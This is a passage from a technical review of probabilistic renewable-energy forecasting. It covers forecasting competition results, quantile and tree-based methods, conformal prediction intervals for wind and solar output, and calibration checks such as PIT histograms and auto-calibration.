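The Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2014 (GEFCom2014) did much to make quantiles the usual form for these forecasts. It had separate contests for wind, solar, electricity demand and prices, and attracted 581 participants from 61 countries (Hong, Pinson and colleagues, 2016, *Probabilistic energy forecasting*). Entrants had to submit 99 percentiles for each forecast (Hong, 2014). The organisers scored entries by averaging the pinball loss over all periods and all levels from 0.01 to 0.99 (R-bloggers, *Global energy forecasting competitions*).

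Any predictive distribution can supply 99 quantiles, so the organisers could rank parametric and non-parametric entries on one scale. Entrants could also train their models on the loss that decided the ranking. *Probabilistic gradient boosting machines for GEFCom2014 wind forecasting* (Landry, Erlinger and colleagues, 2016) describes the winning entry in the wind contest, which fitted boosted trees independently for each quantile and wind zone. A second layer of models then used information from correlated wind farms. *GEFCom2014* (Nagy, Barta and colleagues, 2016) describes the entry that came second, which combined a quantile regression forest with boosted trees and used isotonic regression to put the resulting probabilities in order.

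Later contests also used the pinball loss. For one of these, a 2020 wind power contest, Browell combined tree-based models with smoother regression models and got better results than with either alone (*Quantile combination for the EEM20 wind power forecasting competition*, 2020).

### The 2024 competition

The trading contest described earlier also had a forecasting track, which used the same 3.6 GW portfolio of 1.2 GW of wind and about 2.4 GW of solar power. By 09:20 UTC each day, teams submitted nine quantiles, at levels 0.1 to 0.9, for each half-hour of the next day. Browell and colleagues report the average pinball losses in MWh, with "day" meaning 8 am to 8 pm.

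| Team | Night | Day | All hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVK | 13.48 | 30.88 | 22.18 |
| UI BUD | 15.74 | 30.60 | 23.18 |
| Rnt | 17.35 | 31.93 | 24.64 |
| GEB | 16.99 | 33.32 | 25.16 |

The winning team, SVK, built its forecasts in four steps:

1. It trained boosted trees separately for wind and solar power, and separately on each of three weather models. Each model forecast all nine quantiles.
2. It capped the forecasts at the available capacity, using public notices of outages.
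3. For each level, it combined the 27 quantiles from the three models with a linear quantile regression.
4. It added the wind and solar quantiles level by level, with a small adjustment for the correlation between them.

Most teams used boosted trees, including many that did badly, so the trees alone don't explain SVK's win. Weather data probably helped more. SVK found that adding its third weather model, a Norwegian ensemble that the organisers had not supplied, improved its score on 2023 data by 8%, which is more than its 4% lead over UI BUD. But UI BUD came second without any extra weather data, and did slightly better than SVK during the day. SVK's whole lead came at night, when nearly all the output was wind. The cable fault was still limiting Hornsea 1, and many teams forecast too much wind power, so careful handling of the fault may have mattered as much as the choice of model.

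Rnt came third without using trees. It had its own AI weather models, trained on conventional weather analyses and on data from weather stations, radar and satellites. It fed their embeddings, the lists of numbers these models use to represent the weather internally, into neural networks that forecast wind and solar power. The result shows that a very different method could compete with boosted trees, but one entry can't show whether AI weather models are generally better for this purpose.

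The fourth-placed team trained a separate boosted-tree model for each of 101 levels, from 0.001 to 0.999 (Pu, Fan and colleagues, 2025, *A Hybrid Strategy for Aggregated Probabilistic Forecasting and Energy Trading in HEFTCom2024*). In a six-month test on data from 2023, combining models based on two weather services reduced the pinball loss for wind by 6% compared with the better service alone, but made almost no difference for solar power.

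Pu and colleagues also looked at how to add wind and solar forecasts. Adding the quantiles of the two forecasts gives the quantiles of the total only if wind and solar output always rise and fall together. If they are instead independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 10 MW, the 0.9 quantile of each is 12.8 MW above its mean. Adding the two puts the 0.9 quantile of the total 25.6 MW above the combined mean, but the correct figure is 18.1 MW. The team instead worked out the probability of every combination of wind and solar output. This gave narrower intervals, but reduced the pinball loss by less than 1% compared with adding the quantiles.

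### Trees and weather ensembles at Belgian wind farms

The Belgian offshore study described earlier, *Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting with Tree-Based Machine Learning and Weather Ensembles*, used boosted trees to build a normal, a quantile and a diffusion model. The nine farms together have 399 turbines and over 2 GW of capacity. The inputs were day-ahead forecasts of wind speed and direction from five weather models, for one point at the centre of the offshore zone. The hourly training data excluded periods of likely curtailment. The table gives averages over the nine farms, as percentages of capacity.

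| Method | Mean absolute error | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Power curve | 16.9 | – |
| Physical wake model | 11.9 | – |
| Gaussian process (assumes a normal distribution) | 8.4 | 6.3 |
| Trees, normal distribution | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| Trees, quantile regression | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Trees, diffusion model | 8.0 | 5.6 |

The diffusion model's error was 53% lower than the power curve's and 33% lower than the wake model's. (A sentence near the end of the study swaps these two percentages.) Both physical models treat the weather forecast as exact, whereas the trees can learn to correct it, so the comparison doesn't mean that wake physics is unimportant.

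The weather inputs made a larger difference than the type of distribution. The diffusion model's mean absolute error was on average 17% lower with all five weather forecasts than with a single one. The best of the three tree-based methods had an error only 6% lower than the worst.

The diffusion model was also much slower, at 0.3 seconds per forecast against 61 millionths of a second for quantile regression. That hardly matters for a few dozen forecasts a day, but having to tune the model is more of a drawback. With the default settings, its CRPS was 1.8% on the training data but 6.0% on the test data, a clear sign of overfitting.

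### Parametric and quantile methods for solar power

The Hungarian solar study by Mayer and colleagues tests more directly whether to assume a shape, because nearly all its methods used the same 51 solar power forecasts, one for each member of an ECMWF ensemble. The researchers trained the methods on data from seven plants from 2019 to 2022 and tested them on data from 2023. The table's last column shows the part of the CRPS that comes from poor calibration. Both scores are percentages of average daytime output.

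| Method | CRPS | Part due to poor calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 21.33 | 7.63 |
| EMOS, censored normal | 18.95 | 1.66 |
| Network, censored normal | 18.58 | 1.97 |
| Linear quantile regression | 18.65 | 0.46 |
| Quantile network | 18.18 | 0.44 |
| Bernstein quantile network | 18.19 | 0.83 |
| Non-crossing quantile network | 18.20 | 0.47 |

Dropping the assumed shape lowered the CRPS by 0.30 points for the linear methods and 0.40 for the networks. Replacing linear formulas with a network lowered it about as much, by 0.37 points with the censored normal and 0.47 with quantile regression. A parametric network therefore had a slightly lower CRPS than linear quantile regression, although its calibration was worse. Preventing quantiles from crossing brought no further gain, perhaps because four years of data were enough to keep them mostly in order.

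Mayer and colleagues also checked intervals with a nominal coverage of 96%. The raw ensemble's intervals contained at most about 67% of outcomes at any time of day. All the corrected forecasts had nearly perfect coverage from 08:00 to 14:00 UTC, and the best quantile methods kept it at all but the earliest and latest times. The parametric network had the narrowest intervals of the corrected methods, partly because it was overconfident, as on the clear-sky mornings described earlier.

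The differences between the three quantile networks and the other methods were statistically significant, but a 2% improvement over the parametric network is modest. The researchers removed daytime records with zero output, which they took to be faults or maintenance. The results therefore don't show how well either approach handles plants that stop unexpectedly.

### Few data in the tails

Quantile methods are weakest at extreme levels, because few observations lie near those quantiles. Among 1,000 past hours, output exceeds its 0.99 quantile in only about ten. If 100 of those hours were windy, output exceeds the quantile in about one of them, and there is a 37% chance that it does so in none. Neighbouring hours also tend to have similar errors, so they provide less information than the same number of independent hours.

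A correct parametric model does better here. Suppose 1,000 independent forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 MW. The table gives the typical error in estimating two quantiles, either by counting outcomes or by fitting a normal curve.

| Level | Counting outcomes | Fitting a normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 MW | 0.32 MW |
| 0.99 | 1.18 MW | 0.61 MW |

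At level 0.99, counting would need nearly four times as much data to match the fitted curve's accuracy. The fitted curve loses this advantage if the true distribution isn't normal.

Trees also can't extrapolate. A quantile regression forest never forecasts more than the highest output in its training data, and boosted trees level off beyond the range of theirs. Pu and colleagues found that as solar capacity in the east of England grew from 2,609 to 2,741 MW, models trained on older data forecast too little output on sunny days. Correcting each quantile with a simple curve, refitted daily to recent output, reduced the pinball loss for solar power by 10%.

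Quantile regression therefore suits a farm with several years of data and frequent hours near zero or full output. For a new farm with a few months of data, a parametric model may well be safer, and Mayer and colleagues expect such models to do best when data are scarce. Alternatively, the forecaster can pool data from similar sites, as Kocsis and Baran did, or use a parametric curve only for the tails, as Dantas and Browell did.

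The competitions and comparisons provide little evidence about extreme quantiles. The 2024 contest scored only levels from 0.1 to 0.9, and the Belgian study only levels from 0.05 to 0.95. A grid operator that needs the 99% quantile to size its reserves cannot assume that the winner of such a contest would also be best at that level.

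## Conformal prediction and its coverage guarantee

The methods described so far don't ensure that a 90% interval will contain 90% of outcomes. A parametric model can have the wrong shape, and quantile regression can fit its training data too closely. When Somers trained boosted trees to forecast the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles a day ahead, the intervals contained only 83% of outcomes at Kelmarsh and 78% at Penmanshiel, a Scottish wind farm.

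Conformal prediction corrects any forecaster's intervals using the forecaster's errors on past hours that it did not train on. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed it from the late 1990s. The method brings average coverage up to a stated level without assuming any shape for the distribution. However, it assumes that the order of the data carries no information, which isn't true of weather data.

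### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version puts an interval around a point forecast. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe four steps:

1. Divide the past hours into a training set and a held-out set of n hours, and fit the model to the training set only.
2. Give each held-out hour a score, such as the absolute difference between output and forecast.
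3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. Subtract this score from each new forecast to get the lower end of the interval, and add it to get the upper end.

With 19 held-out hours and a 90% target, k is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the adjustment is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 17 MW, a forecast of 40 MW gets an interval from 23 to 57 MW.

The forecaster must not use the held-out hours in any earlier decision. If they are also used to choose between two models, the chosen model's errors on those hours will tend to be smaller than its errors on new ones, and the guarantee no longer holds. A 90% target also requires at least nine held-out hours, and a 99% target at least 99, because with fewer, k is larger than n.

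### Conformalised quantile regression

Split conformal prediction with absolute errors gives every hour an interval of the same width, which is a poor fit for wind and solar power. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, start instead from two quantile forecasts, which already form an interval that varies with the weather. They change only the score:

score = the larger of (lower end − output) and (output − upper end)

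The score is positive if output falls outside the interval and negative if it falls inside. In the linear example from the previous section, the interval was 20 to 52 MW when the power-curve forecast was 40 MW. An output of 58 MW would score 6, and an output of 45 MW would score −7.

Suppose the 19 held-out hours have these scores, in MW:

−16, −14, −13, −12, −11, −10, −9, −8, −7, −6, −5, −4, −3, −2, −1, 1, 3, **4**, 9

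Four scores are positive, so the original intervals contained only 15 of the 19 outcomes, or 79%. The 18th smallest score is 4, so the forecaster moves both ends of every new interval outwards by 4 MW. The interval of 20 to 52 MW becomes 16 to 56 MW, and an interval of 8 to 32 MW in lighter wind becomes 4 to 36 MW. If the 18th smallest score had been −3, the forecaster would have moved both ends inwards by 3 MW.

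Romano and colleagues tested the method on eleven datasets, on subjects such as medical spending and bicycle hire. Intervals from a quantile neural network covered 88.5% of outcomes before the adjustment and 90.1% after it, while their average length fell by 6%. The researchers had also tuned the quantile levels, which probably explains the shorter intervals. Split conformal prediction around an ordinary neural network gave the same coverage, but its intervals were 54% longer than the adjusted ones.

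The method can also adjust each end of the interval separately, so that at most 5% of outcomes are expected to fall above the interval and at most 5% below it. This would suit a producer who pays more for shortage than for surplus. Adjusting the ends separately made the neural network's intervals 13% longer.

### Why the 18th score gives 90% coverage

The scores S₁, …, Sₙ₊₁ are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same however we reorder them. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, and some dependent scores do too.

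The coming hour's score, still unknown, and the 19 held-out scores make 20 in total. If the 20 scores are exchangeable and have no ties, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the smallest) to 20. Output falls inside the adjusted interval exactly when the new score is no larger than the 18th smallest of the 19 held-out scores. This happens when its rank among the 20 is at most 18, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%.

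The same argument works for any n and any score. Without ties, it gives

1 − α ≤ P(output falls inside the interval) ≤ 1 − α + 1 / (n + 1)

The lower limit holds even with ties. The argument uses only ranks, so it doesn't depend on how the forecaster made the original interval or how good the model is.

For the same reason, the guarantee does not limit how wide the intervals are. A poor model has large held-out errors, so it gets wide intervals, as day-ahead persistence did at Kelmarsh.

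The 90% is also an average over all the held-out sets the forecaster might have drawn. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for independent hours, the long-run coverage from one set of 19 held-out hours follows a beta distribution with parameters 18 and 2. Its standard deviation is 6.5 percentage points, and coverage has an 8% chance of being below 80%. With 1,000 independent held-out hours, the standard deviation is about one point.

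The guarantee applies only to marginal coverage. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that conditional coverage cannot be achieved for an arbitrary continuous distribution. The forecaster may never have seen an hour with exactly the coming hour's weather, and so cannot learn from past data alone how output varies in that weather.

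### When the order of the data matters

Romano and colleagues divided their data at random, which makes the held-out and test cases exchangeable. A wind forecaster cannot do this, because the held-out hours always come before the hours to be forecast.

Seasonal changes in forecast errors are one reason coverage can fall below the target. Suppose a forecaster's errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10 MW in summer and 15 MW in winter. A 90% interval calibrated on many summer hours would be ±16.4 MW and would contain only 73% of winter outcomes.

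Autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring hours to have similar errors, usually harms average coverage less. If conditions are otherwise stable and the held-out record is long, the adjustment will still be about right. But misses come in runs, so even if the intervals contain the actual output in 90% of hours over a year, output might fall outside them for most of one stormy day.

Changes in capacity matter too. If a farm grows from 100 to 150 MW, errors that used to be 4 MW will be nearer 6 MW. Somers avoided this by measuring output as a share of the capacity of the turbines that were reporting. That works for a single farm with good records but is harder to do for a region where households keep adding solar panels.

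Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, show how badly this can go with a record of Australian electricity use. For a long stretch of it, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target. They also prove a limit on the loss. If hour i has a fixed weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, then

loss of coverage ≤ (sum of wᵢdᵢ) / (1 + sum of wᵢ)

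Here dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole series would change if hour i and the coming hour swapped places. It is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give any event. If the data are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and no coverage is lost. Otherwise, the forecaster can reduce the limit on the loss by giving little weight to hours unlike the coming one. Nobody knows the dᵢ in practice, so the formula is more useful for choosing a method than for calculating a guarantee.

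### Keeping the adjustment up to date

If conditions drift slowly, the most recent hours are the most like the coming one, so the easiest repair is to use only a window of recent scores. Barber and colleagues instead give scores less weight as they age, for example 1% less per hour, which kept coverage close to 90% on the Australian data. Both repairs make the adjustment less stable because it relies on fewer scores. With a decline of 1% per hour, the weights of even a very long record add up to only 100 hours' worth of scores.

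Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, responds to the misses themselves. It replaces the fixed α with a value that changes after every outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 if the outcome was outside the interval and 0 if it was inside, and γ sets the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and each success raises it by 0.001. These changes balance when one outcome in ten is a miss. If αₜ falls below zero, the method gives an unlimited interval, which cannot miss, so αₜ rises again. Long-run coverage therefore approaches 90% even for data that are not exchangeable.

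But a forecaster can reach 90% coverage in the long run by alternating between intervals that are far too wide and far too narrow. With γ = 0.05, three misses in a row lower αₜ from 0.1 to below zero.

### Six forecasters at two British wind farms

Somers tested these methods under realistic conditions at Kelmarsh in 2024 and Penmanshiel in 2023. The six forecasters ranged from persistence to TabPFN, a general-purpose AI model for tables of data. Somers retrained the models every 30 days, allowed six hours for weather forecasts to arrive, and used a score only once its outcome would have been known. The standard adjustment came from conformalised quantile regression and was calculated from the latest 1,000 scores.

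The table shows day-ahead results for three of the forecasters, with interval widths given as a share of capacity. ARIMA is a classical time-series model with normally distributed errors, and the bootstrap ensemble combines models trained on random resamples of the data.

| Forecaster | Farm | Coverage before | Coverage after | Width before | Width after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | Kelmarsh | 83% | 90% | 0.38 | 0.41 |
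| Boosted trees | Penmanshiel | 78% | 90% | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | Kelmarsh | 84% | 90% | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | Penmanshiel | 84% | 90% | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| ARIMA | Kelmarsh | 92% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| ARIMA | Penmanshiel | 92% | 90% | 1.01 | 0.85 |

Average coverage came close to 90% for every forecaster, although the data were not exchangeable. Intervals that had been too narrow became roughly 10 to 25% wider, while ARIMA's became narrower. Somers also used the interval score, which is the interval's width plus a penalty for misses, so lower is better. Across forecasters, farms and lead times, the score stayed the same or improved in 30 of 36 comparisons and rose by less than 0.3% in the others, so the extra width was worthwhile by this measure.

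Adaptive methods helped mainly at short lead times. Even when Somers picked the best method in hindsight, it improved the interval score by an average of only 3.5% at 30 minutes and 1.2% at three hours, and made it 1% worse a day ahead. This is probably because day-ahead feedback arrives a day late, when the weather that caused the misses may have passed. Large steps were especially harmful. With γ = 0.05, the boosted trees at Kelmarsh still had 90% coverage a day ahead, but their average width was 0.71 instead of 0.41.

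### Separate adjustments for calm and windy hours

A forecaster can still aim for 90% coverage within a few broad groups of hours. Somers grouped the scores by forecast wind speed (below 5 m/s, 5 to 11 m/s, and above 11 m/s) and adjusted each new interval using only scores from its group. This method is called Mondrian conformal prediction. The rank argument then applies within each group if the hours in it are exchangeable.

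The table gives day-ahead coverage for three cases. "Pooled" is the standard adjustment, which uses scores from all wind speeds together.

| Forecaster and farm | Adjustment | Low wind | Medium wind | High wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA, Kelmarsh | None | 99% | 96% | 45% |
| | Pooled | 96% | 94% | 53% |
| | By wind speed | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| Bootstrap ensemble, Penmanshiel | None | 99% | 83% | 63% |
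| | Pooled | 99% | 89% | 79% |
| | By wind speed | 91% | 90% | 91% |
| TabPFN, Kelmarsh | None | 92% | 90% | 89% |
| | Pooled | 92% | 89% | 89% |
| | By wind speed | 91% | 89% | 88% |

The pooled adjustment corrected the average coverage of ARIMA's intervals, but they still missed nearly half the outcomes in high wind. Adjusting by wind speed fixed most of this. Across all six forecasters, it also made the intervals 2 to 4% narrower on average than pooling did. TabPFN's intervals were already reliable in all three wind-speed groups, so adjustment could improve them very little.

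Somers also measured how much energy fell outside the intervals when the actual wind was high. Compared with the pooled adjustment, separate adjustments cut the average by over 40% at both farms, from 0.23 to 0.13 MWh per half-hour at Kelmarsh and from 0.50 to 0.29 MWh at Penmanshiel. At Penmanshiel, the pooled adjustment had not reduced it compared with the original intervals. But the groups depend on the weather forecast, so separate adjustments could not correct the intervals for the hours described earlier, when high wind arrived after a forecast of average wind.

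The Belgian offshore study, *Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting with Tree-Based Machine Learning and Weather Ensembles*, also applied conformal prediction to its quantile forecasts, holding out all of 2023. Calibration was hardest when the forecast wind was too light to start the turbines, and next hardest when it was strong enough for full output. A single adjustment for all hours can't correct errors that differ between these conditions.

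### Weighting past hours by their resemblance to the coming one

If hours are grouped by forecast wind speed with a boundary at 11 m/s, a held-out hour with a forecast of 11.1 m/s isn't used to set the interval for an hour with a forecast of 10.9 m/s. *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction* (Moradi, Tanneau and colleagues, 2025) instead weights each held-out hour by how similar it is to the coming one in time of day, season, recent output and forecast weather. The paper applies this method to published day-ahead solar forecasts for 1,149 American sites in 2019, starting with two months of held-out data and updating the adjustment daily.

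The table gives the average daylight coverage of 90% intervals, then their average width as a share of capacity. The context-aware results use weights that decline smoothly as similarity falls.

| Grid operator | Original | Unweighted adjustment | Context-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT (Texas, 226 sites) | 47.9%, 0.21 | 90.1%, 0.48 | 89.8%, 0.46 |
| SPP (central US, 172 sites) | 58.8%, 0.21 | 89.3%, 0.36 | 90.4%, 0.31 |
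| MISO (mainly Midwest, 751 sites) | 71.2%, 0.20 | 91.2%, 0.25 | 90.4%, 0.23 |

Nearly all the gain in coverage came from the ordinary adjustment. In ERCOT, the Texas grid, it more than doubled the width of the intervals, which shows how overconfident the original forecasts were. Using context made the intervals narrower than those from the ordinary adjustment, by 14% in SPP and 10% in MISO but only 4% in ERCOT. Moradi and colleagues had no weather forecasts for the ERCOT sites, which may explain the smaller reduction there.

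For a whole grid's total output, the original forecasts were better and context helped more. In MISO, the context-aware adjustment raised coverage from 82% to 92% while making the intervals 29% narrower. The ordinary adjustment widened the intervals by nearly the same amount at every hour, whereas the context-aware one widened them in the morning and evening, when they had been too narrow, and often narrowed them around midday.

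Adaptive conformal inference did much worse in this study, with only 73% coverage at the Texan sites. The method may have adapted too slowly, because Moradi and colleagues tried step sizes of at most 0.001, a tenth of the smaller one that Somers reported.

### The same settings in four climates

In *Climate-Invariant Conformal Prediction Intervals for Multi-Horizon Solar and Wind Forecasting*, Gangwar, Bains and Brahma (2026) tested whether one set of rules could work everywhere without tuning. They forecast sunlight and wind speed, not power, from one to 12 hours ahead in Phoenix, De Bilt, Cape Town and Seville. Their method divides each error by the disagreement among seven boosted-tree models, so intervals widen when the models disagree. It calibrates the upper and lower ends of each interval separately, and groups solar hours by time of day and wind hours by how much the models disagree.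 A final scaling factor raises coverage on the held-out data to 96%, above the 95% target.

The model's intervals covered 95.5 to 95.8% of solar observations, compared with 89.5 to 92.3% for six other models with split conformal intervals. Its interval score for solar was 35% lower than that of the best of the six one hour ahead and 16% lower 12 hours ahead. For wind speed, its score was 37% lower one hour ahead but no better 12 hours ahead.

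The solar comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage. Gangwar and colleagues attribute the other models' low coverage to their constant width, but constant-width intervals can still reach 95% on average. Night hours may explain the low coverage. If half the held-out hours were at night, when solar forecasts rarely miss, 95% coverage over all hours would mean only about 90% in daylight, and the study scored only daylight hours. A fairer comparison is with split conformal intervals around the same seven-model ensemble, which covered 95.2 to 96.3% of outcomes. The full method's interval score was still 29% lower than theirs at one hour ahead and 11% lower at 12 hours.

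Gangwar and colleagues also tried dividing each solar group by season. This worsened the interval score by 8 to 12% and did not make coverage more even across the seasons. Each group had only about a quarter as many scores, so the adjustments became noisier. More data might make finer groups worthwhile, but a forecaster with a short record is probably better off with a few broad ones.

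## Calibration and sharpness

Conformal adjustment can bring almost any forecaster's average coverage close to 90%, but the resulting intervals can still be too wide to be useful, as with day-ahead persistence at Kelmarsh. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, distinguish calibration from sharpness. Calibration is the statistical consistency between forecasts and outcomes. If a forecaster gives many events a probability of 30%, about 30% of them should happen. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast distributions are. Forecasters can measure it without knowing any outcomes, usually as the average width of their prediction intervals.

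The paper's rule is to maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Under this rule, a user first rules out forecasters whose probabilities are wrong, then chooses the one with the narrowest intervals from those that remain. The order matters because anyone can produce narrow intervals by overstating their confidence.

### Coverage at each end of the interval

The simplest check of calibration compares empirical coverage with nominal coverage. But an interval can have the right coverage even if both its ends are too high or too low, as Gneiting and colleagues point out in their study of solar forecasts. In hour A, output is equally likely to be anywhere from 30 to 50 MW. An interval from 31.8 to 49.8 MW has 90% coverage, but output falls below it 9% of the time and above it only 1% of the time. A producer who expected a 5% risk of output below the interval would face almost twice that risk.

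It is therefore better to check each end of the interval as a quantile. Output should be below the 0.05 quantile in 5% of hours and below the 0.95 quantile in 95%.

Even a correct 90% interval will show some deviation from 90% coverage by chance. Over n independent hours, its observed coverage has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / n). For 200 hours that is 2.1 percentage points, so observed coverage from about 86% to 94% is consistent with a correct interval. The range is wider in practice because forecast errors are autocorrelated.

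### The probability integral transform

The probability integral transform, or PIT, lets forecasters check all the quantiles at once. It is F(Y), the value of the forecast's cumulative distribution function at the output that occurred, and it puts outcomes from very different hours on the same scale. For example, an output of 45 MW in hour A has a PIT value of 0.75, and so does an output of 60 MW in hour B, where output is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 80 MW.

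If F is correct and continuous, the PIT value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, because for every level p

P(F(Y) ≤ p) = P(Y ≤ quantile at level p) = p

*Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management* (Diebold, Gunther and Tay, 1998) popularised this check. The forecaster plots a histogram of the PIT values from many hours, and the histogram should be roughly flat if the forecasts are calibrated. In a histogram with 20 bins, the middle 18 bins contain the outcomes that fell inside the central 90% interval.

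In *Verification*, Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017) compared several incorrect forecasts with 100,000 outcomes simulated from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table gives the percentages that follow from their settings.

| Forecast | PIT below 0.1 | PIT above 0.9 | Coverage of 90% interval | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 10% | 90% | Flat |
| Too narrow (standard deviation 0.75) | 17% | 17% | 78% | U-shaped |
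| Too wide (standard deviation 2) | 0.5% | 0.5% | 99.9% | Humped |
| Too high (mean 0.5) | 22% | 4% | 86% | Slopes down |

When forecasts are too narrow, too many outcomes land in their tails, which raises both ends of the histogram. When forecasts are too wide, outcomes collect in the middle. A downward slope means the forecasts tend to be too high, and an upward slope means they tend to be too low.

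Seasonal bias can also produce a U shape. Suppose a forecaster's distributions have the right spread but are one standard deviation too high in summer and one too low in winter. Over the whole year, 20% of PIT values would be below 0.1 and 20% above 0.9. Widening the intervals would improve their coverage, but removing the seasonal bias would be better.

For an ensemble, the equivalent is a rank histogram. The forecaster counts how many members are below the outcome. With 50 members, the count has 51 possible values, which are all equally likely if the ensemble is calibrated.

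### Hours with zero output

The PIT needs a small change when a forecast gives a single value a positive probability. If a forecast gives zero output a 20% chance, F(0) is 0.2, so every hour with zero output has a PIT value of exactly 0.2. Even a perfect forecaster's histogram would have a spike at 0.2 and a gap below it.

The solution is to spread these hours out at random:

PIT = F(y−) + U × (F(y) − F(y−))

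Here F(y−) is the forecast probability of an output strictly below y, and U is a random number between 0 and 1. An hour with zero output then gets a random value between 0 and 0.2. If the forecast gives full output a 15% chance, an hour at full output gets a value between 0.85 and 1. With this change, a correct forecast has a flat histogram again, although the plot varies slightly with each draw of the random numbers.

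Zero output also raises coverage. In the same example, the 0.05 quantile is zero, and output can't fall below it, so the correct central 90% interval contains 95% of outcomes. This may explain part of the excess coverage that Somers found in light wind. A forecaster who lowered the upper end to bring coverage down to 90% would set the 0.95 quantile too low.

### Four forecasters with flat histograms

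A flat histogram does not prove that a forecast is good. Gneiting and colleagues demonstrated this in 2007 with a simulation of 10,000 rounds. In each round, the computer draws a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. This number stands for everything a forecaster could know about the current weather. The computer then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. Four forecasters try to predict it:

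- The ideal forecaster knows μ and issues exactly the distribution that the outcome comes from.
- The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2.
- The unfocused forecaster knows μ but averages the correct distribution with a copy of it shifted by 1, up or down at random.
- Hamill's forecaster, which comes from a 2001 example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, picks one of three wrong distributions at random. Two have the right spread but are 0.5 too high or too low. The third has the right centre but a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 1.

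| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% interval | Average width of 90% interval | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |

All four histograms are essentially flat. Hamill's forecaster has a flat histogram because its two biased distributions together produce a U shape, and its wide one produces a hump that almost exactly fills it. The forecaster is not perfectly calibrated, but the share of PIT values below any level is within 0.32 percentage points of the correct figure, a difference that is very hard to see in a plot.

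The climatological forecaster shows most clearly why calibration can't identify the best forecaster. Its distribution is correct for all rounds taken together, so it passes the calibration check without using any information about the current round. The earlier interval of 8 to 72 MW, issued for both hour A and hour B, is such a forecast. It has 90% coverage but is 64 MW wide, while the correct intervals for the two hours are 18 and 72 MW wide, an average of 45 MW.

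Diebold and colleagues pointed out that every user would prefer the ideal forecaster, whatever the user's costs. The histograms and the coverage don't distinguish it from the others, but the interval widths do, with the climatological intervals 41% wider than the ideal ones. The CRPS, which reflects both calibration and sharpness, also ranks the ideal forecaster first and the climatological one last.

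### Probabilistic, marginal and auto-calibration

A forecaster whose PIT values are uniform is probabilistically calibrated. Marginal calibration compares the forecasts with the long-run record of outcomes instead. It requires that, for every level y,

average of F(y) over all forecasts = share of outcomes at or below y

If a farm's output was below 20 MW in 30% of hours last year, the forecast probabilities of an output below 20 MW should average 30% over those same hours of the year. Gneiting and colleagues check this by plotting the difference between the average forecast probability and the observed frequency at every output level. The difference should stay close to zero.

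A forecaster can be probabilistically calibrated without being marginally calibrated, and the reverse is also possible. The unfocused forecaster is probabilistically calibrated, but it isn't marginally calibrated, because its forecasts taken together have a variance of 2.5 and the outcomes have a variance of 2. Now suppose a forecaster issues B's distribution for every hour A and A's distribution for every hour B. If the two kinds of hour are equally common, the average of the forecast distributions still matches the distribution of outcomes, so the forecaster is marginally calibrated. But its 90% intervals contain all the outcomes in the A hours and only 22.5% of those in the B hours, or 61% overall, so it isn't probabilistically calibrated.

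A forecast can have both properties and still not be trustworthy. Gneiting and Resin (2021) prove this in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* with an example that has three possible outcomes, here called low, medium and high output. The forecaster issues each of three forecasts equally often.

| Forecast chance of low, medium and high output | True chance |
|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
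| 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

Each outcome has an average forecast probability of one third and happens a third of the time, and the PIT histogram is perfectly flat. But whenever the forecaster gives medium output a 50% chance, it happens 80% of the time.

Auto-calibration rules this out. It requires that, among all the hours with the same forecast distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution:

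F(y) = P(Y ≤ y, given that the forecast was F)

Auto-calibration implies both probabilistic and marginal calibration. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) reviews how these and other kinds of calibration are related. The climatological forecaster is auto-calibrated too, because it issues only one distribution and the outcomes follow it. Even this strict kind of calibration therefore does not reward a forecaster for using information about the weather, which is why the rule also requires sharpness.

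### Reliability diagrams

Full auto-calibration is difficult to check because a forecaster rarely issues the same distribution twice. A reliability diagram simplifies the check by restricting it to a single event, such as output below 20 MW. It plots how often the event happened against its forecast probability. For a calibrated forecaster, the points lie close to the diagonal.

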